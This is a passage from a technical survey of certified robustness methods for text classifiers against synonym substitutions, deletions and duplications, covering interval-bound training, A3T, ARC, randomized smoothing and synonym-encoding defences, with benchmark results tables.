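In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions, with the same network design, careful tuning and one strong verifier. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP adds a weighted interval loss to an adversarial loss, much as Jia and colleagues add one to the ordinary loss.

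| Training | Largest change | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 91.27% | – | – |
| Adversarial | 2 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Interval | 2 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 2 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| Interval | 8 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 8 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

For changes of up to 2, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points and interval training lowers it by 23.8. The interval-trained network is also less accurate under attack, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from making robustness provable rather than from robustness itself. MTL-IBP recovers 11 points of clean accuracy and certifies 8 points more of the images than interval training does. For changes of up to 8, it recovers 6 points of clean accuracy and certifies the same share of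 images to within a fraction of a point. Heavy regularization is therefore closer to necessary for large regions than for small ones, where it is wasteful.

Certified training loses much less accuracy on text than on images. On SST it lowers accuracy by 3 points, and the certified network is the most robust of the four when robustness is measured by enumeration. The shallow networks and the many words without any replacement probably both help. Three changes in a short sentence may be like the image setting with the small region, and a review in which every word may change may be like the one with the large region, but the image results aren't enough to tell.

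Lighter training also makes verification slower. The verifier used for MTL-IBP splits a problem into cases and may spend many minutes on one image, whereas interval proofs take milliseconds.

A penalty can lower clean accuracy without giving any certificate. The curvature penalty of Bouri and colleagues left their convolutional network with 79.4% clean accuracy on IMDB, about 10 points below ordinary training and 2 below interval training. It reduced the LSTM's accuracy by less than a point. Part of the difference may come from the activation function, because they used tanh instead of ReLU in the convolutional network so that its curvature wouldn't be zero almost everywhere. Their earlier penalty, on first derivatives alone, didn't lower either network's clean accuracy on IMDB.

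### Why tighter bounds don't simply fix it

If loose bounds cause the damage, training with tighter ones should repair it. In practice it often makes things worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with several kinds of bound. They scored the tightness of each bound by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained network, so higher is tighter. (This score is unrelated to the ratio by which Mao and colleagues measure tightness.)

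| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN uses backward linear relaxation, DeepZ uses zonotopes, and CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden values and a backward pass for the scores. hBox also works backwards, but it replaces any ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with plain interval bounds.

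The optimizer must cause at least part of the drop. On any fixed network, hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies, because each of its bounds is at least as tight. The weights that IBP training found would therefore also give at least 86.8% with hBox. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so it missed weights that were at least 3.1 points better. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter bound can never do worse.

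They trace the difficulty to discontinuity and sensitivity in the training loss, two problems that interval bounds don't have. The loss is discontinuous because CROWN switches a ReLU's lower line from 0 to z when the upper limit u on its input reaches |l|. If l is −1 and a small change in the weights moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lowest value of the line drops from 0 to −1. The gradient describes only how the loss changes on the near side of the jump, so it gives the optimizer no information about the jump itself. The loss is also sensitive, meaning that a bound depends on the weights in such a complicated way that the gradient is a poor guide even over a short step.

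The results of interval training also depend on optimization. Jia and colleagues found that changing the training schedule, with the network and the lists held fixed, changed certified accuracy by up to about 20 points. But better tuning seems to help certified accuracy more than clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, it raised the certified accuracy of interval training on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 2, from a previously published 52.85% to 55.99%, while clean accuracy rose only from 66.84% to 67.49%. The remaining loss of more than 20 points seems to come from the objective itself.

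Wang and colleagues' new vectors avoid this conflict because the later layers don't have to do as much to keep the intervals small, and training still uses the well-behaved interval loss. The large gain on IMDB is good evidence that wide input boxes caused much of the original accuracy loss on text.

### Small networks and larger models

Network size can't explain the drop from 89% to 81% on IMDB, because both figures are for the same architecture. Enlarging a certified network doesn't help much either. Jia and colleagues tried it without success, and in image experiments by Mao and colleagues, doubling the width raised the clean accuracy of interval training from 67.93% to 68.06%. In networks of 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at 7 layers.

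Network size explains part of the accuracy gap between certified networks and the best available classifiers. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, an ordinary BERT reaches 92.1% on IMDB, about 3 points more than the ordinary convolutional network of Jia and colleagues. The gap between BERT and the certified accuracy of 2019 therefore consists of about 3 points from the smaller network, 8 from certified training and 7 from reviews without a certificate. The newer word vectors give a certified accuracy of 84.78%, which shrinks the gap to about 7 points. If the ordinary convolutional network scores 89.7%, as in the same comparison, its smaller size accounts for a third of that gap and certification for the rest.

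Current language models are far larger than BERT, which dates from 2018, and may well be more accurate. On IMDB, even a model without errors would be only 11 points ahead of the ordinary convolutional network, which is less than the 14.8 points between that network's clean accuracy and the certified accuracy of the 2019 method. With the newer vectors, certification lowers accuracy by only about 5 points, so the gain from a current model could exceed the loss from certification.

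The restriction to small networks probably lowers accuracy more on SNLI than on film reviews. On SNLI, the ordinary bag-of-words network scores 17 points below 100%, and certified training lowers accuracy by about 10 points. No model should reach 100%, given how often annotators disagree, but a larger model can use word order, on which entailment often depends. The bag-of-words network loses that order when it adds up the word vectors of each sentence.

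The two losses aren't independent, since people certify small networks because interval bounds are too loose for large ones. Randomized smoothing avoids that restriction and most of the loss in clean accuracy. Bouri and Saoud list three such methods for BERT on IMDB, with clean accuracies from 91.5% to 93.5% (the highest for *SAFER*), compared with 92.1% for BERT without a defence. Training with the later *UniT* loss gave a certified accuracy of 89.04%, about 3 points below the clean accuracy of ordinary BERT, but the guarantee is only probabilistic and the word lists differ from those of Jia and colleagues. Smoothing doesn't require narrow intervals in any layer, so the network can fit the data more freely, but each certificate takes many predictions.

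## Certificates for user-defined sets of word-level edits

Synonym lists leave out many harmless edits, such as dropping a "the" or typing a word twice. These edits also change the length of the text, which a method with one box per position can't represent. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, gave users a small language for describing such edits and a way to train networks against them, and added certificates a year later.

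### The specification language

A transformation has two parts. The matching condition picks out the words or phrases that an attacker may edit, and the replacement function lists what may take their place. To delete stop words (very common words such as "the" and "to"), the condition matches every word on a stop list and the replacement is the empty string. A specification gives each transformation Tᵢ its own budget δᵢ:

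S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}.

Take the text "to the movie" and a specification with two transformations, each with a budget of one. The first deletes "to" or "the", and the second replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". The perturbation space holds nine texts:

| | Keep "movie" | Use "film" | Use "movies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | to the movie | to the film | to the movies |
| Delete "to" | the movie | the film | the movies |
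| Delete "the" | to movie | to film | to movies |

Edits may not overlap, so each word of the original text can take part in only one edit. If the second transformation could also replace "the" with "this", that would add "to this movie" and "this movie". The attacker couldn't both replace and delete "the", so the space would grow to 11 texts, not 12. The rule also forbids editing the result of an earlier edit, which excludes chains such as "great" to "decent" to "adequate".

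Because the budgets are separate, a specification with two deletions and two substitutions allows four changes in total but never three substitutions.

Conditions can match whole phrases, so users can write rules for a particular kind of text. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues wrote a specification that swaps "this is" with "it is" and "the movie" with "this film", deletes "one of" from phrases like "one of the most", and doubles a question or exclamation mark. The attacker may use each of these edits once, along with two synonym substitutions. The language doesn't check grammar or meaning, so whoever writes the specification has to.

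### A3T: searching for some edits and bounding the rest

Augmented abstract adversarial training (A3T) splits the specification into two parts. It searches for damaging edits from the first part, then uses interval bounds to cover all edits in the second. In the word-level experiments, the first part contains deletions and duplications, and the second contains synonym substitutions.

The split exists because some edits change a text's length. A3T computes its bounds from Huang and colleagues' hull, stretched by the sum of all the budgets being bounded. That construction treats a text as one long vector, so it cannot combine texts of different lengths. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a workaround for inserted and deleted characters, in which they ran every variant through the network up to the layer that pools all positions and drew the box there. This handles only one edit, because stretching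 the box no longer covers larger budgets, and it took 16.8 seconds per text on AG News, compared with 16.2 for plain enumeration.

For each training text, A3T proceeds as follows:

1. Search the deletions and duplications for altered texts with a high loss, and keep two of them.
2. For each of the two, compute an upper bound on the loss over all permitted synonym substitutions.
3. Train on the larger of the two bounds.

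The loss that A3T trains on can be below or above the true worst-case loss, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Suppose two altered texts, A and B, have losses of 0.4 and 0.9 under their worst synonyms, and the search finds only A. The true worst case is 0.9, but A3T trains on the interval bound for A, which could be 0.6 or 1.2.

One version of A3T uses HotFlip for the search, and another tries every deletion and duplication. Even the second can miss the worst case because it keeps only two texts, and a text it discards may become the worst one after synonym substitution. Bounding every altered text separately would give a valid upper bound but would require one interval calculation per text.

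A low A3T loss therefore does not prove that a classifier is robust on a given text, so Zhang and colleagues had to measure robustness by enumerating the text's variants. This is feasible for short sentences. With up to four deletions and two synonym substitutions, a 56-word sentence had at most 68,002 variants.

The SST experiments used the convolutional network of Huang and colleagues. The attacker could delete "and", "the", "a", "to" or "of", duplicate any word, and replace a word with its closest PPDB synonym of the same part of speech, using each type of edit at most twice. The first figure in each pair is clean accuracy and the second is enumerated accuracy, both in percent.

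| Training | Deletions, synonyms | Duplications, synonyms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4 / 64.4 | 82.4 / 47.9 | 82.4 / 42.4 |
| Random variants | 80.0 / 66.0 | 81.5 / 49.7 | 81.0 / 46.2 |
| HotFlip | 80.8 / 68.3 | 80.8 / 56.0 | 81.2 / 51.0 |
| A3T with HotFlip | 80.2 / 70.2 | 79.9 / 57.7 | 78.8 / 55.1 |
| A3T with full search | 79.9 / 71.2 | 79.0 / 62.7 | 77.7 / 59.8 |

For duplications and synonyms, A3T with full search raises enumerated accuracy by 14.8 points over ordinary training and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points. HotFlip would have been a poor substitute for enumeration here, because with all three kinds of edit, the network trained on HotFlip's texts keeps 69.0% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, 18 points more than its enumerated accuracy. For synonyms alone, Huang and colleagues had found gaps of about 2 points or less.

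Duplication reduces accuracy the most. Raising its budget from one to four lowered the fully searched network's enumerated accuracy by 11.4 points, whereas the same increase for synonyms lowered it by 1.9. In a network trained for deletions and synonyms, raising the deletion budget from one to four lowered it by only 1.1. Duplication probably has a larger effect than deletion because an attacker can duplicate any word, including the ones that carry the sentiment, but can delete only five particular words.

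Even where every edit can be bounded, the bounds can be too imprecise. For two kinds of length-preserving typing error, training on bounds alone reduced clean accuracy on SST to 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T with full search.

### ARC: grouping the states of an LSTM

Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, gives certificates for LSTMs. An LSTM's state at any point in a text depends only on the words up to that point, so variants that begin with the same words share their first states. ARC can compute these shared states once and store them (memoization).

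ARC sorts the states into groups by how many words of the original text it has processed and how many edits of each kind it has used. Let A(j, d, s) be the group after the first j words with exactly d deletions and s substitutions. A state can enter this group in three ways:

- Keep word j: feed it to the LSTM from each state in A(j − 1, d, s).
- Delete word j, if it is a stop word: copy the states in A(j − 1, d − 1, s) unchanged.
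- Replace word j: feed its synonyms to the LSTM from each state in A(j − 1, d, s − 1).

A duplication feeds the same word to the LSTM twice. For "to the movie" and the specification above, the groups are:

| Words processed | Edits used | What the LSTM has read |
|---|---|---|
| to | none | "to" |
| to | one deletion | nothing |
| to the | none | "to the" |
| to the | one deletion | "the" or "to" |
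| to the movie | none | "to the movie" |
| to the movie | one deletion | "the movie" or "to movie" |
| to the movie | one substitution | "to the film" or "to the movies" |
| to the movie | one of each | "the film", "the movies", "to film" or "to movies" |

The last four groups contain all nine texts. The number of texts can still grow very quickly, so ARC stores one box for each group instead of a list of states. One box holds the states after "the" and "to", another holds the word vectors of "film" and "movies", and the interval rules carry these boxes through the LSTM. When several boxes enter the same group, ARC joins them into the smallest box that contains them all. At the end, it joins the boxes of the final groups and bounds the class scores.

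This example takes seven LSTM steps on boxes, while running the nine texts separately would take 21 ordinary steps. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text, the number of transformations and the product of the budgets, while the number of texts grows combinatorially.

ARC handles edits that change the text's length because it aligns variants by how much of the original text it has processed. After a deletion, later words enter the LSTM one step earlier.

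The certificate is sound because every step keeps all reachable states inside the boxes. It is incomplete because joining [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which contains values that no text produces. The analysis still enforces the edit budgets because texts with different numbers of edits stay in different groups until the end. Zhang and colleagues describe the dynamic programming of Xu and colleagues as the special case that allows only substitutions.

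The method extends to tree-LSTMs, which combine words along a sentence's grammatical structure, and to LSTMs that read in both directions, which require a second run on the reversed text with reversed edits. If a network averages or attends to all its hidden states, the method needs extra groups for unfinished edits. For example, if an attacker swaps "to" and "the", the state after the new first word belongs to a half-finished edit.

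### What ARC certifies

Training on ARC's bounds works like other certified training. The table gives results for LSTMs on SST, with a budget of two for each edit. Each cell lists clean, certified and enumerated accuracy, in percent.

| Training | Deletions, synonyms | Duplications, synonyms | Deletions, duplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 / 4.6 / 68.9 | 84.6 / 0.6 / 55.1 | 84.6 / 1.2 / 65.2 |
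| HotFlip | 84.0 / 4.3 / 74.6 | 82.5 / 0.0 / 62.0 | 84.4 / 0.0 / 68.7 |
| ARC | 82.5 / 72.5 / 77.0 | 80.2 / 58.7 / 64.0 | 82.6 / 69.4 / 74.6 |

After ARC training, certified accuracy is about 5 points below enumerated accuracy, so the bounds are fairly tight. The 58.7% for duplications and synonyms corrects the 55.4% in the 2021 paper. Zhang (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* that the original program had included some texts with three duplications. The old certificates were therefore valid but covered more than the specification required.

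Accuracy under the HotFlip attack gives the wrong order for two of these networks. For duplications and synonyms, the HotFlip-trained LSTM has 75.9% accuracy under the attack and the ARC-trained LSTM has 70.0%, but the ARC-trained LSTM is 2 points more accurate by enumeration. The mismatch is more extreme for the two-directional LSTM. HotFlip training raised its accuracy under the attack from 63.4% to 76.6%, but its enumerated accuracy was 55.5%, slightly below the 56.1% from ordinary training.

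With the film-review specification, the ARC-trained LSTM reached 82.3% clean accuracy, 74.2% certified accuracy and 77.1% enumerated accuracy. Tree-LSTMs were harder to certify. On five-label SST, when words could be duplicated or replaced with synonyms, ARC certified 17.1% of sentences, while enumeration found 37.6% to be robust.

Zhang and colleagues also report that ARC's LSTMs are more robust than A3T's convolutional networks, by 6.8 and 6.3 points on the two specifications they compared. Those leads are over A3T with HotFlip, and they shrink to 5.8 and 1.3 points against A3T with full search. The ordinary LSTM was already more robust than the ordinary convolutional network. Relative to these ordinary networks, full-search A3T gained more than ARC for duplications and synonyms, 14.8 points against 8.9, though ARC has the clear advantage that it can prove its results.

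A model trained with both methods can be robust on many more sentences than can be certified. One LSTM, trained on interval bounds for duplications and on synonyms found by search, had the highest enumerated accuracy of the hybrids for that specification, 66.7%, but ARC could certify only 16.8% of the sentences.

### Comparison with certificates for synonyms

ARC can be compared with earlier methods on synonym substitutions alone. The table shows certified and enumerated accuracy for bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB, with one and two substitutions. ARC computed all the certificates and trained a separate network for each substitution budget.

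| Training | Clean | One synonym | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training of Jia and colleagues | 76.8% | 67.0% / 71.0% | 64.8% / 68.3% |
| ASCC | 82.8% | 0.0% / 81.5% | 0.0% / 80.8% |
| ARC | 87.7%, 86.3% | 77.8% / 82.6% | 71.0% / 78.2% |

Jia and colleagues' method trains against unlimited substitutions, a much stronger attack than the test includes. Much of ARC's advantage probably comes from training with the test's limit on substitutions. ASCC, which searches the convex hull, gives the more robust network against two synonym substitutions, although it provides no certificates.

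On SST with three synonyms, ARC's LSTM and the convolutional network of Huang and colleagues are almost equally robust by enumeration, at 77.9% and 76.5%. But ARC certifies 73.3% of the sentences, while the stretched hull certifies only 44.5%. Stretching by the budget evidently leaves far more robust sentences uncertified than keeping separate groups for each number of edits.

POPQORN, an older verifier for recurrent networks, took 12.7 minutes per sentence, while ARC took 0.17 seconds. On ARC's own network, ARC certified 67% of 100 SST sentences with three synonyms and POPQORN certified 22%, though POPQORN crashed on 45%. On an ordinary LSTM, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC 5%, as one would expect, since POPQORN tracks linear relations. POPQORN was also at a disadvantage because it certifies balls, and each ball had to be large enough to include the farthest synonym.

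The randomized smoothing of *SAFER* certified more IMDB reviews than ARC when two words could be replaced with synonyms from *SAFER*'s lists. On ARC's network, smoothing certified 86.7% of reviews and ARC certified 79.6%. On a network trained with random variants, smoothing certified 89.7% and ARC certified 0.1%. However, smoothing's certificates are probabilistic, need thousands of samples per review, and cover only substitutions.

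### Larger budgets

Zhang and colleagues tested the certificates for the LSTM trained for two duplications and two synonym substitutions by raising the limits on both kinds of edit together.

| Budget for each edit | Certified | Enumerated | Under HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 61.9% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 45.0% | – | 67.9% |
| 5 | 41.7% | – | 67.6% |

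These figures predate the correction, so the certified ones are somewhat too low. When the budget rises from one to three, certified accuracy falls by 14.2 points and enumerated accuracy by 5.4, so most of the decline in certified accuracy comes from looser bounds. With a budget of five, the largest perturbation space holds about 10¹⁰ texts, which makes enumeration infeasible, and robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 41.7% and 67.6%. Certifying the whole test set still took only 3.6 minutes on average.

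Deletions are much easier to handle. In the network trained for deletions and synonyms, certified accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 72.2% as the maximum number of each edit rose from one to three.

### Certificates for any edit

Another approach to changes in length drops the list of permitted edits altogether. *CERT-ED* (2024) aims to guarantee that the label survives any r edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one token, whatever the token is. The classifier gets its answer by deleting tokens at random many times and counting the votes for each label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a certificate of this kind. If each token disappears with probability p, then r edits can change a label's share of the votes by at most

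1 − pʳ.

If each token is deleted independently with probability p, all r substituted tokens disappear with probability pʳ, and what remains is the same as for the original text. The substitutions can therefore change a label's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ, which is 0.19 for p = 0.9 and two substitutions. A label with 75% of the votes then keeps at least 56%, and any other label can reach at most 44%, so the prediction is certified. With three substitutions the limit is 0.271, which guarantees the label only 47.9% of the votes, too few for a certificate. A higher p certifies more substitutions for the same vote share but leaves the classifier fewer words to read, on average only a tenth of them at p = 0.9.

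Like the certificates of *AdaptDel*, these guarantees hold only with high probability. They also cover edits that no user would want to include, such as inserting "not", whereas a specification for ARC can exclude them.

### Transformers

Zhang's *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* extends ARC to transformers that read from left to right, which raises two difficulties. The first is that a transformer adds a position encoding to each word vector, and this encoding is a vector that depends on the word's place in the text. If an attacker deletes "to" from "to the", "the" moves to the first place and needs the encoding for position 1. Zhang therefore represents a word that moves from position j to position i by the sum of word vector j and position encoding i. ARC's groups already record both i and j.

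The second difficulty is that attention uses every earlier position, whereas an LSTM step uses only the previous state. Boxes stored for all the earlier positions could include texts with more substitutions than the budget allows. Suppose a text "A B" allows "a" for "A" and "b" for "B", but only one substitution in total. The variants are "a B" and "A b", but a box around both also contains "a b", which has two substitutions.

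Zhang avoids this by computing attention as a running average. Let sᵢ be the attention score of position i and vᵢ its value. Starting from a total weight W₀ = 0, each position updates the total and the average f:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + exp(sᵢ)

fᵢ = (Wᵢ₋₁·fᵢ₋₁ + exp(sᵢ)·vᵢ) / Wᵢ

The final average equals the usual softmax-weighted sum, but each step now needs only the result of the previous one, so ARC can group and join the states as it does for an LSTM. (Zhang writes the same formulas with logarithms and sigmoids.)

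The experiment used a one-layer transformer with two attention heads on SST, with up to two duplications and two synonyms.

| Training | Clean | Enumerated | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Random variants | 80.5% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| HotFlip | 79.8% | 71.2% | 14.2% |
| ARC | 79.2% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

ARC training lowers clean accuracy by less than a point here. The ARC-trained transformer's certified accuracy is 6 points higher than the LSTM's, and its enumerated accuracy is nearly 9 points higher. Much of that lead comes from the architecture, since the transformer is already 8 points more robust than the LSTM with ordinary training. HotFlip training comes within 1.5 points of ARC in enumerated accuracy, but the verifier can prove little about the resulting network.

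The transformer has no layer normalisation, which Zhang leaves for future work, and the running average is slower on graphics cards than the usual matrix multiplication. A more basic limitation is that ARC can't handle BERT. Each position in BERT also attends to later words, so the state after a prefix depends on the rest of the text and ARC can't reuse it.

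## Giving all synonyms the same code

Another way to defend a classifier, including one as large as BERT, is to use an encoder that replaces every word with a code before classification. If a word and all its permitted replacements share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input. Programmers call this canonicalization, which means converting equivalent inputs to one standard form.

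Write π(w) for the code of a word w and g for the classifier that reads the codes. The prediction for a text x of L words is

f(x) = g(π(x₁), …, π(x_L)).

Suppose π(w) = π(xᵢ) for every position i and every w in S(x, i). Then every text in the perturbation space produces the same sequence of codes and gets the same label. The proof assumes nothing about g, so the network can have any depth and be trained in the usual way. Checking a text takes one table lookup for each listed word. The guarantee also holds for synonyms that split into different numbers of subwords, because the tokenizer receives the same code for all of them.

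### Synonyms of synonyms

Giving all synonyms the same code is difficult because synonymy by distance isn't transitive. Suppose that "good", "decent", "passable" and "poor" lie on a line, each 0.4 from the next, and that words count as synonyms up to a distance of 0.5. Then only neighbours are synonyms. But "good" must share a code with "decent", "decent" with "passable", and "passable" with "poor", so all four words get the same code. In general, an encoder that never separates two synonyms must give one code to each connected group, meaning all the words linked by chains of permitted replacements.

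Jia and colleagues computed these groups for their own neighbour lists. One group contains 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Since 24,389 words have no neighbours, only 6,489 are left for the smaller groups. Three quarters of the words that have neighbours would therefore share a single code, and Jia and colleagues rejected the idea because it would lose too much information.

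A single bad link between two groups of synonyms merges them completely, even if the groups have little to do with each other. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists 30 neighbours of "on" among counter-fitted vectors, including "toward" and "about" but also "dates", "relation" and "days". A limit of eight neighbours would drop most of that list, but any bad link that remained could still merge two unrelated groups.

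### What a chain of substitutions implies

The large group also limits classifiers that use no encoder. Take a sequence of texts x⁰, x¹, …, xⁿ where consecutive texts differ by a single permitted replacement. A classifier that is robust on every text gives consecutive texts the same label, so it gives the whole sequence one label. Because "good" and "bad" belong to one group, such a sequence leads from "a good film" to "a bad film", and the classifier must give both the same label.

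The argument works even if each substitution is allowed in only one direction, because robustness at the original text ensures that both texts get the same label. It also works when the budget allows only a few word changes, because each step changes just one word.

A classifier is therefore robust on every text exactly when its answer depends only on the connected group of each word, so giving each group one code is the only way to achieve this. Such a classifier could still learn something from the isolated words and the small groups, but it could never tell a good film from a bad one. A larger network or a tighter verifier can't change this, because it follows from the word lists alone.

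Filtering replacements by context can break some chains. However, Jia and colleagues' language-model filter compares each replacement with the text it starts from. That text changes at every step of a chain, so several small losses in fluency may pass the filter even if it would reject a single replacement with the same total loss.

### Why certificates at separate texts are still possible

Jia and colleagues nevertheless certified 74.2% of their IMDB test reviews. They could do this because each certificate covers only replacements of the words in the original review, not replacements of those replacements. Suppose, using the four words above, that a classifier labels "a good film" and "a decent film" positive, and "a passable film" and "a poor film" negative.

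| Word in the text | Words the attacker may use | Labels | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good, decent | both positive | yes |
| decent | good, decent, passable | mixed | no |
| passable | decent, passable, poor | mixed | no |
| poor | passable, poor | both negative | yes |

The label must change somewhere along the chain of synonyms from "good" to "poor", and if the synonym lists are symmetric, the two texts on either side of the change cannot be certified. Certified accuracy can still be 100% if the test set contains only "a good film" and "a poor film". High certified accuracy on a test set means few of its texts lie next to such a change.

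If the synonym lists are symmetric, two certified texts with different labels must be at least three steps apart, as in the example, because any variant they shared would have to receive both labels. Real film reviews of opposite sentiment are nearly always much further apart.

An attacker may still replace a word with a synonym, then replace that synonym with one of its own synonyms, and so reach texts that the certificate doesn't cover. *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019) describes a genetic attack that can do this for a fixed number of steps per word. A defender could add the synonyms of synonyms to every substitution set, but each further step brings the sets closer to including every word connected through a chain of synonyms.

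### The Synonym Encoding Method

The same paper proposes a defence, the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), that gives up full invariance and lets some synonyms have different codes. It goes through the vocabulary once. For each word that doesn't yet have a code:

1. If any of its synonyms has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest word that has one.
2. Otherwise the word becomes a new code.
3. Any of its synonyms still without a code take the same code as the word.

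A word keeps the first code it gets, so the result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the words. Suppose it processes "good" first and "poor" second. "Good" becomes the code for itself and "decent", and "poor" becomes the code for itself and "passable". The synonyms "decent" and "passable" then have different codes, so an attacker can still gain something by swapping them. If the algorithm instead processes the words in the order "good", "decent", "passable", "poor", the code of "good" spreads from each word to the next until all four share it, and the classifier can't distinguish "good" from "poor".

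Yang and colleagues give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two groups of synonyms with related but different meanings. SEM gives it the code of one group, so it doesn't share a code with its synonyms in the other.

An encoder can also merge words that differ too much in meaning. A survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), notes that examples in the SEM paper point to problems with treating all the words in a cluster as interchangeable. In one of that paper's attack examples, "the worst film" becomes "the hardest film". An encoder that gave "worst" and "hardest" the same code would weaken one of the clearest signs of a negative review.

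Wang and colleagues tested SEM against four attacks, including one of their own. The table gives accuracy on unmodified text and the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks.

| Data and network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, SEM | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 88.7% | 86.8% | 0.9% | 65.1% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3% | 86.8% | 0.9% | 71.2% |
| AG News, LSTM | 91.8% | 90.9% | 40.0% | 81.8% |
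| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 68.4% | 65.8% | 8.9% | 49.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 71.6% | 69.0% | 10.5% | 48.6% |

SEM costs at most 2.6 points of clean accuracy here and blocks most of the attacks. The attacks used only 200 texts per model, so differences of a few points mean little. (The AG News results for the convolutional network and a two-directional LSTM are identical in every cell, presumably through a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

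If every replacement had the same code as the original word, accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy. For the convolutional network on IMDB, accuracy under attack is 21.7 points lower than clean accuracy, entirely because some replacements have a different code. Raising the maximum distance at which words can share a code makes such replacements rarer but discards more information. On IMDB, accuracy under attack rose until this limit reached 0.5, then slowly fell.

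Yang and colleagues later compared SEM with interval training, allowing the attacker eight synonyms per word. They say the original tests of SEM allowed four. On IMDB, a convolutional network with SEM had 87.6% accuracy on clean text and 61.5% under the strongest of four attacks. With interval training, the figures were 81.7% and 75.9%. SEM therefore keeps more clean accuracy, but interval training makes the network more robust and also provides certificates.

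SEM works with BERT and adds almost nothing to training time. On IMDB, BERT with SEM had 89.9% clean accuracy and between 69.2% and 75.2% accuracy under the four attacks. Ordinary BERT had 92.4% clean accuracy, which fell to between 1.9% and 16.6% under the same attacks. Bouri and colleagues still used SEM as a baseline in 2026.

All of these are accuracies under attack. Wang and colleagues give no certificates, though some would be easy to get. If the classifier labels a text correctly and every permitted replacement has the same code as the original word, the text is robust. For other texts, one can list the code sequences that the attacker can reach and check the classifier's label for each.

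### Robust Encodings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) builds a general method on that idea. The encoder should have stability, meaning that the permitted variants of a text produce few different code sequences, and fidelity, meaning that a classifier can still do its task from the codes. These two goals conflict. A separate code for every word preserves all the information but gives no protection against substitution. Sharing codes among words adds stability but loses information, and a single code for all words would be perfectly stable but useless to the classifier.

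Let ρ(w) be the relative frequency of a word w, and let B(w) be the set of codes that an attacker can produce by replacing w or leaving it alone. Jones and colleagues measure the instability of an encoder by

Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|,

which is the average number of codes the attacker can choose from at one position. For the loss of fidelity, they represent each word by a vector v(w) that has a 1 in the word's own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

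Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²,

where μ(w) is the average of these vectors, weighted by frequency, over all words that share w's code. Merging two common words is expensive. Merging a rare word with a common one costs little, because the classifier learns to read the code as the common word.

The encoder should minimise γ times the fidelity loss plus 1 − γ times the instability. At γ = 0 the best encoder gives each connected group a single code, and at γ = 1 it gives every word its own code. For values in between, the algorithm starts with a separate code for each word and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger reduces the total most, until no merger reduces it.

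Take the four words again and suppose that "good" and "poor" each make up 40% of their occurrences and "decent" and "passable" 10% each. With γ = 0.5 the costs are:

| Codes | Fidelity loss | Instability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all four words | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| "good" with "decent", "passable" with "poor" | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| Four separate codes | 0 | 2.2 | 1.10 |

The middle option is best because it puts the split between the two rare words, which affects few texts. The merging algorithm finds this split, but SEM can produce it only if it processes the words in a suitable order.

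Robust accuracy is then easy to compute exactly for many texts. The number of code sequences is the product of the sizes |B(xᵢ)|, which is usually far smaller than the number of variants. In "a decent film", three words are possible for "decent" and two for "film", so there are six variants. If "film" and "movie" share a code, the middle encoder above leaves two code sequences. Running the classifier on both covers all six variants, so the result doesn't depend on a loose bound or a search that could miss one.

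Long texts can still have too many code sequences to check, since 30 words with two reachable codes each give about a billion. Jones and colleagues count any text with more than 10,000 sequences as a success for the attacker. This rule is sound, but it makes the robust accuracy a lower bound instead of an exact figure.

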